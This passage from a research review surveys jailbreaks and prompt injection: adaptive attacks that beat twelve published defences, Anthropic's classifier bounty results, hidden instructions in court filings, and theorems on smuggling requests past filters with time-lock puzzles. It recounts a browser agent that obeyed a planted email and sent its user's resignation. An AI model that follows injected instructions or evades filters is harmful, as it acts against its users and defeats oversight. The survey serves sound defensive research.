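Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including that the problem looks harder only because researchers have stopped studying toy versions of it. Researchers could restore a budget, for example, by allowing the attacker only to add a fixed-length prefix or make limited changes to a sentence. Rando and colleagues favour such well-defined problems for scientific work, but accept that demonstrations of loosely defined attacks are useful when the potential harm is clear. As with images, a solution to a restricted problem would still leave most real attacks uncovered.

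Some argue that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, while an image classifier has to answer "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are harmless on their own. Their reply seems right for information, but the original argument is stronger for outputs that a program can recognise exactly, such as a particular password.

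A third view is that several imperfect safeguards together may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have protected users, but object that outsiders cannot properly test them when they are complicated and secret.

Newer models are harder to attack than older ones, which many people take as progress. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but they attribute it to better average behaviour and see little improvement in the worst case.

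### A different attacker and a different victim

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker in a prompt injection as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, which changes most of the threat model.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | the user | someone who writes text that the model will read |
| Victim | people whom the output could help to harm, and the developer | usually the user, or the organisation running the model |
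| What the attacker controls | the user's messages | an email, web page or other document |
| Success | the model produces forbidden content | the model acts against the user's wishes |

In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. The user then asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the planted email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

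Attackers have also tried this in court. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, describes Brazilian lawyers who used a petition to instruct the court's AI system to contest it only superficially. The system flagged and blocked the instruction. In Connecticut, a man representing himself used white text hidden in his filings to tell any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court did not use AI to review filings, but Smith points out that the opposing lawyers might well have.

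Success is often easier to define for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. A program can check whether the agent sent the email the attacker wanted, so the tester may not need a judge. The action doesn't have to be harmful in itself. Sending a resignation letter is correct if the user asked for it, so the right behaviour depends on the input, as it does for an image classifier. But there is still no budget limiting changes to the input, because the attacker can write anything in the document the agent reads. Rando and colleagues add that realistic tests need a working environment with tools such as email, which is expensive to build.

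Defenses also reduce usefulness in a different way for language models. An agent that ignores every instruction in every document resists injection, but it can't follow a manual when the user asks it to. Testers therefore need to measure how often a protected agent still completes the user's task.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on websites that use databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a name, the visitor can type something that the database treats as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command first and then supplying the visitor's text separately, as a value that the database never interprets as a command.

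A language model does not separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the email the model has to summarise form one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in his application telling the model to approve him. The model receives both the recruiter's request and the applicant's sentence as ordinary text.

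Developers can put labels around untrusted text and train models to give that text less authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful but not a hard security boundary. The model's response to the labels is learned, and nothing guarantees it for every possible document.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference between language models and SQL databases to grammar. A database can separate commands from values because SQL has exact rules for what each looks like, but natural language has no such rules. The same sentence in an email can be information if the user wants a summary and an instruction if the user has asked the model to do what the email says.

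*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible when a model represents instructions and data in the same way. The claim covers only designs that do not enforce a separation between the two, so it does not rule out prevention through a new kind of model or through restrictions imposed by ordinary code outside the model.

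David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it may lead developers to expect an equally complete fix. *Adaptive Evaluation* places the two attacks in the same family but also concludes that the model cannot enforce the separation. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which comparison will mislead developers less. Both recommend safeguards outside the model.

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

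In December 2025, David C wrote for the NCSC that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it does. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

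OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, also without offering a proof. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected to keep lowering the risk. The statement is somewhat credible because OpenAI was selling the browser agent in question and had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Later statements are no more optimistic about complete prevention. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation of people. One example was an email that read like a colleague's routine message and claimed that the assistant had permission to process employee data. A filter that tries to catch such messages has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore also limits what a manipulated agent can do, for example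 by asking the user before the agent sends information from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but this falls short of a guarantee.

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK warned in joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), that agents inherit the vulnerability to prompt injection of the language models inside them. The agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In June, a researcher from OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

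OWASP's latest list still ranks prompt injection first among the threats to language models, though *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) notes that there have been few incidents. The history of SQL injection is a reason not to be too reassured by that. According to David C, researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves.

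## What adaptive attacks on language-model defences have shown

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted an attack to each defence and got past all 12, in most cases more than 90% of the time. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Image defences had failed in much the same way when some of the same researchers re-evaluated them in 2018 and 2020.

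### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

The 12 defences work in four ways:

- Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting separates trusted text from the rest with special markers, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt that its designers optimised to prevent harmful replies.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
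- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, which are separate classifiers that try to recognise an attack and block it.
- Data Sentinel and MELON use a hidden test that the attacker supposedly does not know about. Data Sentinel, for example, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. The gradient-based attack was GCG. The reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that scored well. The search attack kept a pool of earlier attempts and had a language model rewrite the most promising ones. The human attacks came from more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

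The researchers tested each defence only with the attacks they expected to work. The table gives the result of one automated attack on each defence. The figures for the four filters come from agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Type | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | prompting | search | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | prompting | search | above 95% |
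| RPO | prompting | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | training | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | training | reinforcement learning | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | training | search | 96% |
| Protect AI | filter | search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | filter | search | 94% |
| PIGuard | filter | search | 71% |
| Model Armor | filter | search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | hidden test | reinforcement learning | every case tested |
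| MELON | hidden test | search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures are not comparable across defences, because they tested each defence as its original paper had. An attack on StruQ succeeded if it made the model print a chosen word, while an attack on MELON had to make an agent carry out an action for the attacker. The researchers checked the attacks by hand, so a judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain the results.

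The attackers had some advantages. The search attack had access to each filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not see, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computation. The researchers did not test agents that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks cannot succeed against that design.

### Why old attacks are a weak test

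Designers had often tested their defences on a fixed list of known attacks. AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents, comes with such attacks. When Nasr and colleagues tested the two prompting defences for agents, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The result of a fixed test also depends heavily on the model. With Spotlighting in place, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 1% of the time on one model and 28% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, it never succeeded, even without a defence. The search attack succeeded on 75% of the same tasks, so a tester who used only the standard attack would have wrongly called the model secure.

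Attacks don't carry over well from one model to another. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, saved the texts from 62 successful attacks on three leading models and replayed them. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the original model, but in only 12% of trials on the other two. A fixed list of test attacks mostly contains ones found on other, usually older, models, so a low success rate may only mean that the list is out of date.

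People were still the strongest attackers. The competition and the search attack had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. Between them, the participants succeeded on all 29, while the search attack succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries each. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

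Some defences did make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness, which fits their results for most models. But on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, a drop too large to be chance with 80 test cases. The researchers expect a larger attack budget to raise the rate again, but they did not test this. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

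### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest evidence that a defence can withstand determined attackers comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent only universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person would need reliable help with most of them, so one leaked answer matters much less than a universal jailbreak.

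The system uses two classifiers to monitor the model. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model generates it and can stop the reply partway through. Both are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for this task.

The training examples come from a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain school chemistry but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes example questions and answers for each category on the list. The developers then translate and rephrase these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new examples.

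Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, although nine showed it answering more than six. Many of the partial successes exploited the automatic grading, for example with very long replies that happened to mention enough of the expected points.

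However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product. An improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that could be due to chance, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In the paper, this version faced only automated attacks, of which fewer than 5% succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. The 4,720 hours and the small increase in refusals therefore come from different systems, and quoting them together makes the defence look better than the tests showed.

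Anthropic's website post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public test in February 2025 in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have updated them or investigated users who kept setting them off. Both points suggest that a real attack would take longer, but not that it would fail.

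### A cheaper and stronger version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe further universal jailbreaks of the two-classifier design. One weakness was that the output classifier read the reply without the question, so it could miss content that was recognisably harmful only when read with the question. The researchers switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads both. This was more robust but cost about 50% more to run, so they looked for a cheap way to decide which conversations needed it.

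The first check in the final system is a linear probe. While the protected model writes a reply, its layers produce long lists of numbers, and the probe adds these up with learned weights to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The model already computes these numbers to write the reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

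Paid testers attacked each version. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The costs are relative to the system with two classifiers.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
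| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Linear probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and found no universal jailbreak. The one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover. The system held up much better than the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but it covers only a narrow range of topics and addresses jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

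The reduction in cost is more certain than the gain in robustness. At the rate measured for the two original classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The data therefore suggest that the new system is more robust than the original, but they can't show whether it is more robust than the exchange classifier alone.

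The results also depend on who attacks. In the paid programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the system that used a small classifier followed by a larger one. Experts outside the programme then found several, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak are likewise evidence of how much work the attack takes for people with those testers' skills and tools, but a better attacker might still find one.

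A successful jailbreak may be less useful than it seems, because disguising the questions and answers can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but 32% and 49% under two attacks of the kind that had got past the older classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues find the gap between the two attacks worrying, since attackers could look for methods that reduce the model's capability less.

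### Tests of deployed systems

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of leading models from several companies. Safeguards had improved, but AISI found a way past them in every system it tested (UKTN, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*, 2025). In February 2026, it reported an automated attack that succeeded against the safeguards of the best-defended systems. That year, its testers also took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). These testers attack AI systems for a living, so six hours is not a good estimate of how long an ordinary user would need.

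Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. In its September 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It had set both models' classifiers to block more than necessary while it worked on reducing false alarms. In every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports, Opus 5.5 did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better.

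Failing to find a critical jailbreak means little unless we know how hard the testers looked. Comparing two models also doesn't show how risky either one is in absolute terms. Estimating the danger to a user requires an attack success rate and the number of attempts it is based on.

### How attempts add up

Suppose an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time and attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% for 1,000 attempts, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 5,000 attempts, it is above 99%. A success rate of 0.1% may be acceptable if an attacker can send only one email, but not if a program can send thousands of prompts.

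Jain and colleagues measured how an attacker's success grows with the number of attempts. In each of their 21 scenarios, a defending model has a task such as keeping a password secret or deciding whether to accept a research paper. An attacking model writes part of the defender's input, reads the reply and tries again, up to 15 times. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers ran 945 of these contests, with the same three models as attackers and defenders.

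| Defending model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test with one attempt would have made all three models look almost perfectly secure. Success rates were still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so the last column doesn't show the highest rates attackers could reach.

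Repetition alone could account for much of this increase. A constant 1% chance per attempt gives a 14% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts, which is close to the result for Gemini. To find out whether attackers also learn, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with and without a record of earlier attempts. With the same number of attempts, attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see the record and in none of 36 when they couldn't. Later attempts therefore have a better chance than earlier ones, so a calculation that assumes independence can underestimate the risk.

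The same calculation can also overestimate the risk. An average success rate of 0.1% might mean that the attack always succeeds on one task in 1,000 and never on the other 999. Repeating it on one of those 999 tasks would achieve nothing. Real models show some of this unevenness, which an average over scenarios would hide. When Jain and colleagues ran two of their scenarios 60 times for each model, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a secret password 30 times but never accepted a paper because of faked authority. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed the password three times and accepted the paper 26 times.

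Human attackers don't make independent attempts either. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, on five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter than without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The prizes rewarded short attacks, so participants who found a working attack probably kept submitting shorter versions of it, which would raise the success rate per submission.

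Defenders can make repeated attempts less useful. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests when the defending model started afresh each time, but in 31% when it could remember earlier rounds. An attacker can get around this memory by opening a new conversation, unless the company also tracks suspicious behaviour across conversations and accounts.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

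The number of attempts doesn't show how much computation an attack took, because one attempt with GCG can take far more than one with a ready-made prompt. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore count arithmetic operations in *Risk Under Pressure*. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations. They add up the operations for the target model, the judge and any model that helps to write the attack, then report the average number per harmful request by the time half of the requests have succeeded.

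They compared GCG with two attacks that need less computation, using open models of up to 8 billion parameters and allowing up to ten attempts per request. In PAIR, a language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. The template attack picks at random from eight known ways of disguising a request. The table gives the computation needed, in trillions of operations, against Tulu 3, a model whose developers released a version from each stage of its training.

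| Version of Tulu 3 | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any assistant training | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| After training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| After training on preferred answers | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After reinforcement learning (final version) | 504 | 72 | 26 |

The final version, which people would normally use, was easier to attack than the version trained only on example answers. With templates, the success rate after ten attempts was 90% against the final version and 50% against the other. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that safety training can protect a model against one attack while making it more vulnerable to another. For a small Qwen3 model, it lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. A fairly small model judged whether the attacks succeeded, so all these rates include its mistakes.

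An attack can take more computation mainly because the target model is larger, rather than because it is harder to fool. GCG needed 20 times as much computation against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. But each token takes about 14 times as much computation in the larger model, so most of the increase comes from running the larger model rather than from extra attempts.

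Cryptographers consider a system secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence which fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors does not meet this standard. The models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested fell much further short of it. Even GCG, which needed the most computation of the three attacks, took at most ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about three minutes per request.

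The measured effort needed to break a model also depends on which attacks the tester knows. Someone who tried only GCG on the final version of Tulu 3 would estimate the effort at 504 trillion operations, about 20 times what the templates needed. The easiest attack found so far gives an upper limit on the effort the easiest possible attack would take, and this limit falls whenever someone finds an easier one. It can fall even faster once attackers share what they have found. The high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest classifiers took 30 hours to discover, but someone who copied it would need only the time to send the prompts, at least until Anthropic fixed it.

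## Impossibility theorems for prompts and filters

Testers may miss an easier attack however long they search. Some theorists have instead tried to prove that an attack must exist whatever the defender does. Three of their theorems concern models trained to behave well, filters that block dangerous prompts, and programs that rewrite prompts before a model reads them. How much each theorem matters in practice depends mostly on whether real systems meet its assumptions.

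### A mixture of good and bad behaviour

Safety training makes harmful replies rare, but it may not make them impossible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a user can elicit a rare behaviour with a prompt of a few sentences.

A language model gives every text a probability. In the framework that Wolf and colleagues call behaviour expectation bounds, this distribution is a mixture of two parts:

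P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved part, which might reflect abusive forum posts in the training data, and P₊ is a well-behaved part. The weight α is the share of P₋ before any prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ.

The theorem also requires the two parts to be distinguishable, meaning that the average of log(P₋(s)/P₊(s)) over sentences s sampled from P₋ is at least β. A larger β means that the parts are easier to tell apart.

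Under these conditions, there is a prompt of about

(1/β) · ( log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 )

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. Here ε measures how close the model's behaviour comes to that of the ill-behaved part, and has nothing to do with a perturbation budget.

The proof uses Bayes' theorem. When the model continues a text, it weights each part by how likely it is that the text so far came from that part. An attacker therefore writes sentences that are typical of the ill-behaved part. Suppose log 1/α is 20 and β is 5, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments. The ill-behaved part then starts with a weight of about one in 500 million. A typical sentence multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 150, so the odds are roughly even after four sentences. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7 sentences. Making the bad behaviour a thousand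 times rarer would add only 1.4 more.

Some common precautions also add little protection. If the developer generates 100 replies and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the attacker's prompt needs to be only about 0.9 sentences longer. With further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that placing a fixed instruction to behave well before every prompt increases the length of the prompt an attacker needs in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies make the attack harder, so the attacker has to write more text in total than in a single prompt.

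### The test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. Nobody knows how to extract an ill-behaved part from a real model, so they made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy on statements that show the opposite of agreeableness. They then gave the original model longer and longer runs of sentences written by the stand-in.

The chat model's predictions moved towards those of the stand-in, and its average behaviour score became negative. The researchers estimated from the shape of the curve that about three sentences would be enough, close to the number needed in practice. Llama 2's default instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. Results were similar for a second behaviour, hostility to immigration.

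The experiment is good evidence that a few sentences in the prompt can shift this model's behaviour to match them, but much weaker evidence that the model contains an ill-behaved part like the one in the theorem, because the stand-in for that part is a separate model. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of α and β are therefore approximate. The behaviours they tested were also mostly matters of attitude. A few rude sentences can set a tone without supplying the knowledge needed for a useful answer about weapons.

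Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times smaller for the version of the model without safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make a bad behaviour rarer but easier to elicit, because the behaviour stands out more clearly from everything else the model does.

### Does the bad part stay bad?

The formal definition requires the ill-behaved part to have an average score of at most γ after every possible prompt, but the proof uses this condition only for the attacker's prompt, which consists of sentences that the ill-behaved part would write itself. The full condition is implausible because people who write abusive posts also write recipes, and a part of the model that reflects their writing would probably continue a recipe normally. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that a run of bad sentences tends to lead to more of them.

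Even this weaker assumption excludes some models. Suppose the probability that a model's next sentence is bad never exceeds 1%, however many bad sentences precede it. The model then produces ten bad sentences in a row with probability at most 1 in 10²⁰. An ill-behaved part that produces a bad sentence at least half the time would produce ten in a row with probability at least 1 in 1,024. Since α times that probability cannot exceed the whole model's probability, α is at most about 10⁻¹⁷. Each further sentence lowers this limit by a factor of 50, so no positive α works for every length, and the theorem does not apply to this model.

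Assuming a positive α is therefore close to assuming that a long enough run of bad text will make the model behave badly. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it does not make a model safe against adversarial prompts. Training has only weakened the behaviour of the model in the example, yet the theorem does not provide a prompt that would bring the behaviour out. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real model can resist long runs of bad text in this way.

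Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, measured how a behaviour becomes more likely as a prompt contains more examples of it. They fitted a formula that separates the behaviour's initial probability from the model's knowledge of how to produce it. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with and without assistant training, they found that the training lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviour but not how readily examples brought it back. This matches the mixture picture, in which training lowers α and leaves the ill-behaved part intact.

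Their experiments on toy models suggest that heavier fine-tuning can do more than change the initial probabilities. They trained small networks on artificial data with five patterns, then fine-tuned them on only one. A little fine-tuning mainly changed the initial probabilities, but enough of it also suppressed the other patterns when the prompt contained examples of them. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning. Simple curves that don't assume a mixture fitted the toy models' behaviour about as well as the Bayesian formula did, although the formula better predicted results for long prompts from those for short ones. The formula's good fit is therefore only modest evidence that the models behave as mixtures.

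There appears to be no published critique aimed directly at the theorem, but Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) offer a rival to it in *Mission Impossible*. They split each prompt into a concept, such as how to make a cake, and a query that surrounds it, and let the attacker rewrite only the query. They model longer passages, whereas the guarantee of Wolf and colleagues covers only the next sentence. Su and colleagues also conclude that nobody can fully prevent jailbreaks, but they openly assume that safety training leaves the harmful answers in the model. In support, they cite experiments in which other researchers obtained such answers by changing how a model picks its words.

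Neither result would apply to a training method that removed the harmful behaviour. Wolf and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover methods that alter a model's internal computations while it runs, or a separate filter that stops the attacker's prompt from reaching the model.

### Puzzles that a fast filter cannot open

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters of this kind. They consider a company that wants to use a powerful model it does not trust. Developers may query the model while training the filter, but the deployed filter cannot use the model's weights. The filter must also let innocent prompts through and run much faster than the model. The speed requirement is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run and would itself need to be made safe.

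Ball and colleagues prove that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that the sender can prepare quickly but that others can open only after a long computation.

The standard design, from 1996, uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number r, squares it t times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by n. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender can take a shortcut because they made n by multiplying two primes, 7 and 11. They divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keep the remainder, which is 4. The answer is then 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to recover them from n in a reasonable time. The solver has to do the squarings one after another,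 so extra computers do not help.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits. To hide this string in an innocent prompt, the attacker takes a program that writes such prompts by making random choices, for example between "Hi" and "Hello", and uses the string to make those choices. The result may read like an ordinary question about baking, and each such question is practically as likely as it would be with truly random choices.

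The model in the proof recovers the choices from the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can detect only a question about baking. If it could reliably pick out the attacker's prompts, it could break the puzzle faster than cryptographers believe possible.

Most cryptographers would accept the assumption about puzzles. A large quantum computer could break the 1996 design, but newer designs may resist one. The theorem depends much more on the choice of model, because Ball and colleagues build the decoding procedure into the model. They admit that their models' behavior is "contrived and deliberately pathological".

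They reply that weaknesses that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, someone stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it is not evidence that any existing model decodes hidden puzzles. A milder version of the problem does exist. Su and colleagues mention jailbreaks written in ciphers and little-used languages, which a capable model may interpret better than a fast filter does. Developers can train a filter to decode a particular cipher, but no training would let a fast filter solve such a puzzle.

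The theorem does not apply to filters that use the model's internal computations, such as Anthropic's linear probe, although that alone does not prove that the probe works. The theorem also does not rule out a filter on the model's replies, since a bomb recipe would be in plain words by then.

### When harm itself is hidden

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters. For every model, they construct a second model that takes about as long to run but produces harmful outputs. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

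The construction again hides a puzzle in random word choices, this time in the reply. It also supplies its own standard of harm, in which an imaginary judge, or oracle, solves the puzzle and declares the reply harmful if the hidden message is harmful. The puzzle takes too long for any practical program to solve, and neither the filter nor the model can consult the oracle when the model is in use.

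The theorem therefore does not imply that an ordinary bomb recipe is hard to detect. Ball and colleagues accept that output filtering is easy whenever harm is easy to recognise. Their harder example is a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients. Such a plan could well get past a filter, but a careful expert might find the problem, and the proof does not show that real harms are as hard to find as the solution to a puzzle.

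Later papers appear to build on these results more than dispute them. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, combine the results with the assumption that safety training makes harmful outputs less likely but never impossible. They put simple filters around a range of models and gave the filters more and more queries. The measured rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero.

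This is weak evidence of a limit. Dutt and colleagues identified harmful replies by keywords, so their count may include harmless replies that mention a dangerous subject and leave out harmful ones that avoid the listed words. They also tested only a few filter designs. And a rate that never reaches zero could still be low enough for most purposes.

### The defence trilemma

A filter could also rewrite a dangerous prompt instead of blocking it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that no rewriter can have all of the following properties:

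- It is continuous, which means that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every output safe.

The theorems model prompts as points in a connected space, where one can move between any two prompts without a jump. A continuous score measures how badly the model's response to each prompt departs from what its developer wants. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ, and the space contains both safe prompts and prompts with scores above τ.

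The proof is easy to follow on a line. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and τ is 0.5. The rewriter must leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. By continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, but the score of 0.5 is not below the threshold. The general proof extends this to any connected space in which distinct points can be separated.

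The same example shows how little the basic theorem rules out. The rewriter could replace every prompt x above 0.5 with 1 − x, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1 and 0.51 becomes 0.49. This rewriter is continuous, leaves every safe prompt alone and makes every prompt above the threshold safe. It fails only on the prompt at exactly 0.5. A developer could fix that by rewriting everything from 0.49 upwards, though this would change a few prompts that were already safe. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the result is harmless if behaviour at the threshold is harmless.

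They also prove that prompts near such a point stay close to the threshold after rewriting, as long as neither the score nor the rewriter changes too abruptly. In the example, rewriting lowers a prompt's score from 0.51 to 0.49, which is safe by only a small margin.

For a whole region of prompts to stay unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues need a stronger condition:

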